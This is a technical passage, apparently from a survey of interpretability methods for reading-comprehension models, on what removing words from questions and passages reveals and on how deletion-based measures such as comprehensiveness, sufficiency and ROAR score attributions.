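When the model knew the answer and the passage also stated it, the probe reported "context" in 87.1% of cases. Brink and colleagues conclude that models overwhelmingly prefer the passage when both sources are available. Removing the passage would suggest the opposite, since by construction the model can answer without it. The two results are compatible if the model reads the answer from the passage whenever it can and uses its memory only otherwise. But no one knows the true source in these cases, and the test with the answer's exact words shows that the probe can mistake an available answer for one the model used. A better test of which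 source the model relied on would be to leave the passage in place and disable the attention heads that copy answers, as Basu and colleagues did.

Errors were up to about 70% more frequent when a model needed its memory but the probe indicated context, and about 30% more frequent when it needed the context but the probe indicated memory. Each model needs its own probe, and the method works best when the answer is a name or another short fact. The probe also gives one label for the whole answer, so it can't identify the sentence that the model read.

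## What models still answer when words are removed

Researchers can also test which words a model needs by removing the same part of every input, such as the whole question or all function words (words like "the" and "of"), and counting how many questions the model still answers correctly. This test doesn't require computing attributions.

### What a pass or a failure proves

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) explain what removing words can show in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*. Let $f$ be a model, $x$ an input with the correct answer $y$, and $\sigma(x)$ the same input with some words removed. If $f(x) = y$ and $f(\sigma(x)) = y$, the removed words weren't needed for the answer. One model is enough to show this, unless it guessed luckily. If $f(\sigma(x)) \neq y$, we learn only that this model failed, and another might succeed on the same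 reduced input.

A model can also fail because the altered text is unlike its training data. When Sugawara and colleagues shuffled all the words of SQuAD passages, BERT's F1 fell from 91.5 to 35.9. A BERT model trained on shuffled passages reached 68.0 on the same test, so more than half of the drop came from unfamiliar input rather than missing information.

If a model can still answer a question after words are removed, that doesn't show that it ignores those words when they are present. If either of two words is enough for the answer, the model can answer without the first word even though it responds to both.

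Many of these tests train a new model on the reduced inputs, so a pass is evidence about the dataset. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) both distinguish cues that exist in the data from cues that models trained on full inputs rely on.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a dataset can contain a shortcut even when a model given only part of the input fails. They used a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence, and the pair of code words determined the label. For example, A with B meant "follows", A with F meant "contradicts" and A with D meant "neither". Each code word appeared equally often with all three labels, so a model that saw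 only one of the sentences could do no better than chance. A model that saw both could get every label right from the code words alone.

They found a milder version of this in real data. A BERT model that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, cutting errors by 15%. One such noun was "camera", which helped the model decide that "The young boy is crying" was a contradiction, because people in the training data often smile at cameras. Removing either whole sentence would not have revealed this pattern.

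### Without the question or without the passage

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) removed the question by pairing each passage and answer with a random question. To remove the passage, they replaced it with random words and put the candidate answers in random places. The table shows F1 for SQuAD and accuracy in percent for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
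|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 sentences from a story and the question is the next sentence with one word missing. The model chooses the missing word from ten candidates. When that word was a verb or preposition, models did slightly worse with the story than without it, presumably because the sentence itself usually shows which word fits.

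In Who-did-What, a model must fill in a person's name missing from a news article, using another article on the same events. With 3.5 candidates on average, guessing would be right about 30% of the time, but the passage-only model reached 52%. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that it had memorized facts about particular people. The CNN dataset replaces names with codes to prevent this, and scores on it fell much further when either the question or the passage was removed.

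The passage-only model scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 artificial tasks in bAbI. On one task it scored 60%, while the model given the full input scored only 39%. Extra information shouldn't make a task harder, so the full model must have been trained badly, and its score is a poor baseline for that task.

Kaushik and Lipton conclude that SQuAD is unusually well designed. But the model was almost certain to do badly on the question-only test, because it had to pick a span from random words that also contained the answers to other questions about the same passage. Feng and colleagues cite the conclusion about SQuAD as an example of one that a failed test can't support, since a shortcut may need a little of both the question and the passage.

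Multiple-choice questions contain more clues to their answers. In tests by Sugawara and colleagues, BERT's accuracy on RACE was 68.8% with the full input, 41.0% without the passage and 34.9% with only the answer options. Random guessing would give 25%, so the options alone contain some evidence of which one is correct.

### Removing kinds of words

In their main experiment, Sugawara and colleagues trained the large version of BERT on unaltered inputs from ten datasets and tested it on altered ones. They replaced each removed word with a token for unknown words, which kept the answer in its original position. The table shows F1 for three datasets and accuracy for RACE. The last column gives the percentage of the original score that remained, averaged over all ten datasets.

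| Input | SQuAD | HotpotQA | DuoRC | RACE | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5 | 63.6 | 58.4 | 68.8 | 100 |
| Content words only in passage | 80.7 | 56.2 | 47.9 | 62.0 | 89 |
| Function words only in passage | 17.4 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 43.2 | 51 |
| Passage sentence most similar to question | 68.5 | 16.9 | 35.8 | 52.1 | 70 |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | 53.7 | 56.1 | 66.8 | 95 |
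| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 43.1 | 35.9 | 59.7 | 79 |
| Words replaced by part-of-speech codes | 61.2 | 16.8 | 18.6 | 26.1 | 47 |
| Question words like "who" and "how" only | 15.2 | 15.0 | 14.2 | 56.7 | 53 |

Most questions that BERT could answer didn't require the passage's function words or the order of its sentences. Shuffling the words within each sentence lowered its scores more, partly because it hadn't been trained on such text. After training on passages shuffled this way, its F1 on shuffled SQuAD passages rose from 62.1 to 82.4. On shuffled HotpotQA passages it reached 66.8, slightly above the score of a model trained and tested on the original text.

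The part-of-speech test, the most revealing one for SQuAD, replaces every word with a numbered code for its part of speech, so "Virgin Mary" becomes "@noun7 @noun8" in both the passage and the question. A word keeps its code within one example but gets a different one in other examples, so the model can't learn what any code means. The codes still show that the question and passage share a noun, and that a candidate answer is a number. A model trained on these codes, with a vocabulary of only 248 items, had an F1 of 61.2. In one example, it correctly picked the three codes for "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" as the person to whom the Virgin Mary appeared.

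Matching words and answer types are therefore enough for many SQuAD questions. This makes it more plausible that BERT's high attributions for matching words reflect a strategy that works. It doesn't prove that the ordinary BERT uses this strategy, because the model in this test was trained only on codes. The strategy also works much less well when there are irrelevant paragraphs. On HotpotQA, the F1 with codes was 56.4 without the eight irrelevant paragraphs and 16.8 with them.

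The researchers checked whether people could still answer 20 questions from each dataset that BERT had originally answered correctly. With only the content words, people could solve all 20 SQuAD questions and 19 of the RACE questions. When all the passage words were shuffled, they could solve only 30% of the RACE questions, while BERT still got 75% right. Some of BERT's correct answers may be lucky guesses among four options, but the gap suggests that it also used cues in the options that people don't notice.

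### Are question-type cues enough?

The last row of the table shows whether question-type cues alone are enough to answer a question. BERT's F1 on SQuAD was 15.2 when the question contained only words such as "who", "when" and "how", compared with 12.0 when it was empty. The cues added about three points on SQuAD and DuoRC, and five on HotpotQA.

The average share of 53% gives a very different impression because it comes mostly from multiple-choice datasets, where BERT does well even without the question, and from SQuAD 2.0. On SQuAD 2.0, the model given empty questions answered "no answer" every time and scored 50.1, because about half of the questions have no answer. It scored the same with only the question words.

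Other results on SQuAD are somewhat higher. In *MRCLens* (2022), Zhong, Wang and Xing applied the same rule to a smaller model that doesn't use BERT, and its F1 fell from 80.6 to 23.6. In 2018, Sugawara and colleagues kept only the first few words of each question. Their model's F1 was 14.9 with one word, 25.0 with two and 44.6 with four, compared with 77.2 for the full question.

The rule used with BERT keeps "how" but drops "many", so it removes part of the cue in questions that ask for a number. Keeping the first two words preserves "how many" but also some content words. Even so, the cue alone can't explain most correct answers on SQuAD. This is compatible with high attributions for the cues, which may only narrow down the candidate answers.

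None of these experiments removes only the cue and keeps the rest of the question, which would test whether the model needs it.

### Reducing a question word by word

A fixed rule removes the same kind of word from every question, while input reduction searches for a short version of each one. Feng and colleagues introduced it in 2018 and applied it to DrQA, a span model older than BERT. The passage stays unchanged, and the procedure works as follows:

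1. Score each question word by gradient times input.
2. Remove the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model again. If it still selects exactly the same answer span, recalculate the scores and repeat.
4. When the answer changes, go back to the last version that preserved it.

To find even shorter questions, the researchers also explored up to five low-scoring words at each step instead of only the lowest.

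In one example passage, John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 for Tesla to develop a lighting system, but Tesla used the money to fund his Colorado Springs experiments. The question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction removed every word of the question except "did". The model still answered "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Reduced SQuAD questions averaged 2.27 words. When crowdworkers answered 200 questions that the model had got right, their F1 was 81 with the full questions and 32 with the reduced ones. Other workers saw each full question with two shortened versions, one from input reduction and one made by deleting words at random. They preferred the version from input reduction only 54% of the time.

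Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the correct answers to proper questions, but never teaches it to be less confident when a question makes no sense. They also ran input reduction on versions of the model saved earlier in training and got similar results, so stopping training sooner wouldn't have solved the problem.

They then trained the model to be uncertain about reduced questions. If $\tilde{x}$ is a reduced example and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all answers, the new training goal is to maximize

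$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers to full questions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. After this training, the model's accuracy on full SQuAD questions was 78.0%, up from 77.4%. The average reduced question grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and people's F1 on reduced questions rose from 32 to 52. The Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened questions of the same lengths had no such effect, so the model hadn't simply learned to give short questions low confidence.

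### Is overconfidence the explanation?

Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, doubt that overconfidence explains why models give the same answer after most of a question's words are removed. Earlier research had found that the confidence of large pre-trained models matches their accuracy better than that of older models. If overconfidence were the cause, questions should have shrunk less for BERT than for older models, but they didn't. SQuAD questions shrank from 11.5 tokens to 2.3 for BERT and 2.7 for XLNet, and HotpotQA questions from 19.0 to 2.1 and 2.6.

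This argument isn't very strong. A model can have accurate confidence on ordinary questions and still be overconfident on fragments. In fact, BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the full one in 85% of SQuAD cases. (Some of this comes from the search, which always removes the word whose absence leaves confidence highest.)

The better evidence is that reduced questions also work for other models. When a model trained on one dataset shortened questions from that dataset, models trained on other datasets could often still answer them. On average, the reduced questions closed 47% of the gap in F1 between randomly shortened questions and full ones. The remaining words must therefore carry some information that is useful beyond one dataset. For example, "What's the name of the United Kingdom's sole remaining news cinema?" was reduced to "news". The passage describes a cinema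 called the Classic as the "last surviving news cinema", so "news" points to the right sentence.

The remaining words were somewhat useful to people too. Human F1 was 42 on questions reduced with BERT, compared with 27 on randomly shortened questions and 91 on full ones. Training BERT for uncertainty raised human F1 on the reduced questions from 42 to 61, much as it had for DrQA, but didn't make the models more reliable in general. Averaged over models trained on six datasets, model F1 on other datasets fell by 2.7 points. On passages with a misleading AddSent sentence, it fell by 0.6 points on average, although it rose by 3.1 for the model trained on SQuAD.

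Longpre and colleagues also report that 40% of the reduced SQuAD questions were empty. This is hard to reconcile with BERT's F1 of 12.0 on empty questions in the 2019 tests. If a good model kept 40% of its answers without any question, its F1 should be above 30. One study deleted the words and the other replaced them with unknown-word tokens, which may explain some of the difference.

A model may keep its answer after words are removed because the remaining words are useful cues, because it is overconfident, or both. "News" may be a good reason to prefer one sentence, but a model should be less certain of its answer when that is the only word left in the question.

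### Where removal and attributions agree

Both approaches show that models often make too little use of content words in questions, such as "Broncos" in the question about where the team practiced, or the nouns that Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced in questions about images.

Some of this agreement is built into input reduction, because the procedure removes the words with the lowest attribution scores. The new information is how many of these words can be removed before the model's answer changes.

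In *How much should you ask?*, Basaj, Rychalska and colleagues (2018) used LIME scores to decide which words to remove from SQuAD questions. They computed the scores once for each question, then removed words starting with the lowest score. When they cut "What type of rock is found at the Grand Canyon?" to "type", the word with the highest score, DrQA still answered "sedimentary". The researchers note that the passage probably mentions only one type of anything.

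In 32% of cases, the model still answered correctly when the question was cut to a single word, and in 10% it needed seven words or more. These figures probably overstate what the model can do, because an answer counted as correct if it shared at least one word with the true answer.

The results of the passage tests are also partly consistent with BERT's attributions. Stop words held few of the top five places in BERT's first layer, and removing function words lowered performance relatively little. Punctuation sometimes scored high, but Sugawara and colleagues never removed it, so their experiment can't show whether those scores were justified.

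### When a highlighted word is dispensable

Later in the reduction of the Broncos question, the remaining words were "Where did practice Super?" The model gave its answer, "Stanford University", a start probability of 0.93 and an end probability of 0.90. Without "Where", these fell to 0.40 and 0.50, but the answer stayed the same. Leave-one-out measures the change in confidence, so it would give "Where" a high score here. That score would be right, because the word accounts for about half of the model's confidence. A test that checks only whether the answer changes would classify the word as unnecessary.

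A word's score can also change as other words are removed. For example, Feng and colleagues reduced the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After the first removal, "advertisement" had the highest leave-one-out score of the remaining words. After the second, it had the lowest, so the procedure removed it.

A toy model shows how this can happen without any error in the calculation. The passage is "Work began in 1924. The bridge opened in 1932." and the question is "After work began, when did the bridge open?" In this model, "began" adds 3 to the score of "1924", "open" adds 2 to the score of "1932", and the rest of the input adds another 2 to the score of "1932". A softmax turns the two scores into probabilities.

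| Words present | Score of "1924" | Score of "1932" | Probability of "1932" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "began" and "open" | 3 | 4 | 0.73 |
| "began" only | 3 | 2 | 0.27 |
| "open" only | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Neither | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

Leave-one-out gives "open" a score of 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 and "began" a score of 0.73 − 0.98 = −0.25. Removing "open" from the full question makes the model answer incorrectly. Step-by-step removal starts with "began", because it has the lowest score. Once "began", which favored "1924", is gone, removing "open" lowers the probability by only 0.10 and doesn't change the answer.

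The opposite happens when two words repeat the same information. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, while step-by-step removal deletes one and then has to keep the other.

A reduced question is therefore enough to produce the answer, but it is not necessarily the part of the original question that produced it. The word "did" may have had no influence on the model's answer to the full Tesla question. Running the model with no question would help to check this. If it still picks "Colorado Springs experiments", that answer is the model's default for the passage, and "did" does not explain it.

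### Masked prompts for language models

Language models can also tolerate missing function words, up to a point. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) removed parts of speech from prompts given to eight models. One of their datasets was BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the models.

| Words kept in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
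|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.5 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| All but determiners, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, "to" and modal verbs | 74.1 | 77.2 | 77.0 |
| Nouns, verbs and numbers | 35.7 | 46.4 | 38.7 |
| Nouns and numbers | 5.7 | 6.7 | 5.5 |

The mildest cut lowered these models' accuracy by 6 to 7 percentage points. The results of the two stronger cuts are weak evidence of what the models need to understand a passage. Guessing "yes" or "no" would be right about half the time, so at 6% accuracy the models must mostly have given no usable answer. Without verbs like "is" or "does", a prompt no longer looks like a yes-or-no question. Keeping only nouns, verbs and numbers also deletes "not", which can reverse the correct answer. Adeyemi and colleagues also lowered the maximum response length at each level, from 400 tokens to 150 in the last row.

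*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies a search similar to input reduction to prompts that contain solved examples. On average, the search removed 65% of the characters without changing the content of the output. The cuts reached 87% for Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 52% for Llama-3.1-8B. Several solved examples of the same task are bound to be redundant, so these results are weaker evidence of how a model reads a single question.

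The order of sentences affects some language models as little as it affected BERT on SQuAD. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave a model the written reasoning for competition math problems and asked it to extract the answer. The model's accuracy was 91.3% with the original text, 90.9% with the lines shuffled and 62.2% with the words shuffled. Removing the question lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. But the question is much less necessary here than for a Wikipedia passage, because a reasoning text is about one problem and usually states its result.

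A strong language model may also pass a test by inferring the missing text. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options of exam questions. On ARC, a set of school science questions, GPT-5 was right 55.7% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

The researchers read 180 of the models' reasoning traces on ARC. In some, the model used a crude shortcut, such as picking the one object that doesn't belong in a kitchen. In others, it tried to guess the question and then answer it. The guessed question had the same meaning as the real one 83% of the time when the model chose the correct option, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong one. Reasoning traces may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but this difference is large. A correct answer on a masked input therefore doesn't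 always mean that the model is careless or the dataset is bad.

### Answers from memory

Without a passage, a span model has nothing to select from, but a language model can still answer from what it learned in training. On the *MGAL* (2026) benchmark of long documents, 12 language models averaged 73% accuracy with the document and 31% without it. Without it, they did moderately well on questions about common sense or general policy but badly when the answer was specific to the document. For example, when the document named two obstacles, a model that hadn't seen it answered "many".

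Memory becomes more important as models grow. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small models of three sizes on SQuAD questions with and without a passage containing the answer. The passage multiplied accuracy by 4.4 for the smallest models, 3.2 for the middle size and 2.6 for the largest, because the larger ones could already answer more of the questions without it. Remembered facts can also reduce accuracy. *MRCEval* (2025) found that large commercial models did worse than smaller open ones when a passage contradicted what they had learned.

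*RECON* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over long texts, gave its 1,604 questions to GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without the texts, to test whether they could answer from memory. It dropped the 190 questions (11.8%) that more than one model answered correctly. This doesn't guarantee that the remaining 1,414 require reading, since a newer model may be able to answer some of them from memory.

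## Scoring attributions by deleting the highlighted words

Researchers also delete words to test an attribution instead of a model. If the highlighted words led to the answer, removing them should lower the model's confidence, and keeping only those words should preserve it. Researchers often judge heat maps by eye instead, which tests only whether they look plausible. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced explanation methods. One in three evaluated its method using only individual examples.

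### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The two standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Let $F_y(x)$ be the probability of the model's original answer $y$ for the input $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F_y(x) - F_y(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = F_y(x) - F_y(r)$$

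where $x \setminus r$ is the input without the highlighted words. Higher comprehensiveness is better, and so is lower sufficiency.

For example, suppose a yes-or-no model is asked whether the bridge opened before 1940 and answers "yes" with a probability of 0.90. An attribution highlights "opened" and "1932". If deleting these words lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.55, comprehensiveness is 0.35. If keeping only these words and the question lowers it from 0.90 to 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05.

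Comprehensiveness and sufficiency detect different faults. If the passage states the date in two sentences and the attribution highlights only one, sufficiency will be good but comprehensiveness will be close to zero. If the answer needs two facts and the attribution highlights only one, comprehensiveness will be good but sufficiency will be poor.

Most methods score every word, so the user has to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and average the results. Their formula also includes the case with no highlighted words, which adds a zero to the average for comprehensiveness. If the answer has a probability of 0.90, even a perfect attribution would therefore score only 0.75.

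For a span model, an attribution can get perfect scores without explaining anything. Suppose the question is "When did the bridge open?" and the attribution highlights only "1932". As with leave-one-out, deleting the answer reduces its probability to 0, so comprehensiveness is 0.90, the maximum. If we delete every other passage word, "1932" is the only candidate left and its probability is 1, so sufficiency is −0.10, the best possible value. Any program could produce this attribution by copying the model's answer. An attribution that highlighted "opened" and "in" would be more informative, but it would get the worst possible sufficiency, 0.90, because the words we kept would not include the answer.

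### ERASER's reading tasks

The reading tasks in ERASER avoid this problem because they have fixed labels. In BoolQ, the model answers yes-or-no questions, and in MultiRC, it labels a proposed answer true or false. In Evidence Inference, it decides whether a medical trial found that a treatment increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. The table shows comprehensiveness before the slash and sufficiency after it.

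| Method | Evidence Inference | BoolQ | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.036 / 0.052 |
| Plain gradient | 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.077 / 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.006 / −0.128 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.213 / −0.079 |
| Random scores | −0.001 / −0.026 | 0.000 / 0.005 | 0.029 / 0.081 |

We can learn little about the attribution methods from the first two columns. The documents average more than 3,500 tokens, too many for their BERT model, so the researchers used an older type of network. Its F1 on BoolQ was 0.47, about what random guessing would score. A model that has learned so little from the passage may not lose much confidence whichever words we delete.

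LIME did clearly better than the plain gradient with a BERT-based model on MultiRC, whose passages are about 300 tokens long, and attention weights did barely better than random scores. Yet attention weights agreed best with the evidence people had marked. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that attention may give plausible explanations that aren't faithful. They consider how to measure faithfulness an open question and describe their two measures as a starting point.

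### Deleting words from SQuAD passages until the answer changes

Ramnath and colleagues (2021) used the model's answer to decide how many words to highlight. They applied integrated gradients to BERT and three older span models, BiDAF, QANet and DCN, and ranked the passage words by the norms of their scores. They then replaced the top-ranked words with zeros, one after another, until the model gave a wrong answer. The removed words are the model's "rationale", and their share of the passage is the flip fraction.

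The researchers calculated flip fractions for about 10,000 SQuAD questions. To compare the rationales with human judgments, they picked 500 questions at random, divided equally among seven question words such as "who" and "why". They asked pairs of people to mark the most important words in each passage, and told them not to mark only the answer. Each pair then tried to settle its differences, and the researchers dropped the questions on which a pair couldn't agree.

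In the table, precision is the percentage of words in the model's rationale that people also marked, and recall is the percentage of human-marked words that were in the model's rationale. Both measures exclude stop words.

| Model | Flip fraction | Precision, with answer | Recall, with answer | Precision, without answer | Recall, without answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7.2% | 94.9 | 17.5 | 22.8 | 5.1 |
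| BiDAF | 16.1% | 85.8 | 19.8 | 29.4 | 8.7 |
| QANet | 16.5% | 83.1 | 19.6 | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| DCN | 21.5% | 65.1 | 26.9 | 22.7 | 14.4 |

The paper's text doesn't match these results. The abstract gives precision of about 40% to 80% and recall of 6% to 19%. The text also gives the loss of precision without the answer as roughly 10% to 20%, but the table shows a loss of 42 to 72 percentage points. The table is the safer source because it lists each model and condition separately.

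BERT has the lowest flip fraction, which makes it the most explainable of the four models by the researchers' definition. However, its rationale often contains little besides the answer. When the question is what Maria Curie was the first female recipient of, BERT's rationale is just "Nobel Prize". Blanking out those two words removes the prize's name from the passage, so the model is very likely to choose something else, however it found the original answer. A more informative test would leave the answer in place and delete only other words.

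The answer also explains BERT's high precision. People usually include the answer among the important words, so a rationale that consists mostly of the answer will agree with them. Fewer than a quarter of the other words in BERT's rationales match the words people chose.

Recall is low partly because the procedure stops as soon as the answer changes, while people could mark all the evidence. We also shouldn't expect a faithful rationale to match the human one. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained BERT on RACE and then deleted the text of the questions. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, although people normally need the question to decide which parts of a passage matter.

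Occasionally, a rationale that Ramnath and colleagues consider uninformative is useful. When asked what color pants the Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50, BERT correctly answered "white", and its rationale was "pants". This is a matching word, and the answer changed when it was deleted, which suggests that BERT needed it to choose the right phrase.

Comparing flip fractions between models is risky. BERT's answers may change sooner because the attribution ranks words better for BERT, because the ranking starts with the answer, or because zeros in the passage disrupt BERT more. Deleting the same number of random words would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that control. BERT's flip fractions also vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points around a mean of 7%, so a small number of questions with very high values must account for much of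 the mean.

### Masked text is unlike the training text

A passage full of zeros or mask tokens is unlike anything the model saw in training on the task, and this mismatch can greatly reduce accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant color, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A classifier trained on photographs altered in this way reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there. Hooker and colleagues conclude that, without retraining, we can't tell whether a model fails because it has lost information or because the input looks strange.

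Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this argument incomplete. If we care about one particular trained model, only replacing the words can have caused its confidence to drop. They object instead that people misinterpret the size of the drop. People expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model didn't learn from that data how to respond to masked text. Its response therefore depends partly on its random initial weights and on other choices people don't expect to matter.

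Suppose a BERT model classifies single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word always leaves a lone mask token, which never occurred in the classifier's training. Two training runs might both give "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but one might give the mask token 0.30 and the other 0.80. The importance of "awful", measured as the drop in that probability, is then 0.65 in the first model and 0.15 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

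One remedy is to include masked inputs in training. Each training example gets a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label. If the remaining words contain no useful evidence, the model should learn to predict from how common each label is. Adding the copies doubles the number of inputs in each batch. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets but raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points.

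The training also changed the deletion scores. The table shows comprehensiveness, multiplied by 100, for BERT on two reading datasets. The last two methods try many sets of words and keep the one with the best score.

| Method | BoolQ, ordinary training | BoolQ, with masked inputs | MultiRC, ordinary training | MultiRC, with masked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 16.8 | 12.2 | 15.5 | 11.8 |
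| LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 | 39.8 | 28.6 |
| Random search | 55.8 | 31.6 | 35.3 | 22.2 |
| Parallel local search | 72.8 | 47.8 | 40.0 | 27.0 |

The scores fell by 24% to 43%. Hase and colleagues explain that strange inputs make it easy to find words whose removal sends the model's confidence to an extreme. That is probably part of the reason, but training on fragments also teaches a model to answer from whatever evidence remains. The new model may depend less on any one set of words, so we can't treat the whole difference as an error in the old scores.

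For models without this training, the choice of replacement matters. Hase and colleagues removed random words in five ways and measured how accurate the models remained on two short-text tasks. The best methods were using BERT's mask token and stopping the network from attending to the removed positions. Vectors of zeros, which Ramnath and colleagues appear to have used, lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than mask tokens did. Once the models were trained on masked inputs, the choice made almost no difference.

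The objection applies to every reading model, but the remedy may not work for all of them. BoolQ and MultiRC are reading tasks, but Hase and colleagues treated them as classification and never masked the question, so their results are good evidence for masking passages when the possible labels are fixed. In a span model, random masking would often hide the answer. Training would then either reward the model for pointing at a mask token or require an extra "no answer" option, and either choice would affect the deletion scores. The problem is milder for language models that write their answers if we remove whole sentences, because the remaining text still looks fairly normal.

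Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show that the measures do little to restrict a model's behavior on masked text. They gave a BERT classifier a detector that recognizes whether an input is intact, contains only the highlighted words or lacks them. The classifier works as before on intact inputs. If the highlighted words are missing, the software sets the confidence in the original answer to 0, and if only those words are present, it sets it to 1.

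On BoolQ, this raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients from 0.03 to 0.73 without changing the answers or heat maps for real questions. With the detector, even randomly highlighted words scored 0.65, while LIME scored 0.09 without it. Ordinary models can also differ in how they respond to masked text, which is another reason not to compare BERT's flip fraction with DCN's.

Some researchers instead score the highlighted words with a separate model trained on randomly masked inputs, as in the EVAL-X test. Hsia and colleagues found that highlights could get optimal EVAL-X scores just by encoding the predicted label, for instance with a different punctuation mark for each label. The separate model may also rely on different words from the model we want to explain.

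### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test example.
2. Replace the highest-scoring part of each input, such as the top 10%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training examples.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test examples and repeat with larger shares.

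In ROAR, deleting the inputs highlighted by a better attribution should cause a larger drop in accuracy. In tests on three image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third common method did no better than random scores. The experiments took 2,700 training runs, five on each of 540 altered datasets. ROAR evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so it doesn't show whether a particular heat map is right.

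The main drawback of retraining is that the retrained model isn't the one the attribution explains. Hooker and colleagues argue that a large drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed parts were informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't drop, the original model may still have used the removed parts, while the retrained model finds the same information elsewhere. They recommend testing with different amounts removed, because accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy of the information is gone.

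*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* notes that a retrained image model can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. This would be a serious problem for span models. If an attribution always highlights the answer and we replace those words with mask tokens, the retrained model could learn to select the masked position. It would still find the answer's position, so under ROAR the highlighted words would appear not to matter.

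Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, question whether even a large drop in accuracy is good evidence for an attribution. They blurred image attributions with a standard filter, which can't add any information about the model. In a version of the paper presented in 2026, blurring lowered the retrained model's accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. Under a variant of ROAR that removes pixels differently, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81.

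They trace this to the shape of the removed area. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left the retrained model with 71% accuracy, but removing one random rectangle of the same size left it with 28%. Scattered pixels are easy to guess from their neighbors, while a large block may hide the whole bird. The published comparison covers only images, but removing a complete phrase from a reading passage could similarly do more damage than removing the same number of scattered words. ROAR would then favor attributions that spread an answer's score to the words around it.

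ROAR measures how much the highlighted words reveal about the label, which may have little to do with what the original model relied on. Suppose the first of two words determines the correct label, but the original model uses only the second. A faithful attribution highlights the second word. If we remove that word and retrain, the new model can still learn to predict the label from the first, so the faithful attribution gets a poor score. An attribution that always highlights the first word would get a perfect score.

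### Removal measures favor removal methods

Scoring attributions by deletion has a more basic problem. If we highlight only one word, its comprehensiveness is exactly its leave-one-out score, which is itself an attribution score. Ju and colleagues therefore argue that these measures compare one attribution method with another, and that neither is the ground truth about the model.

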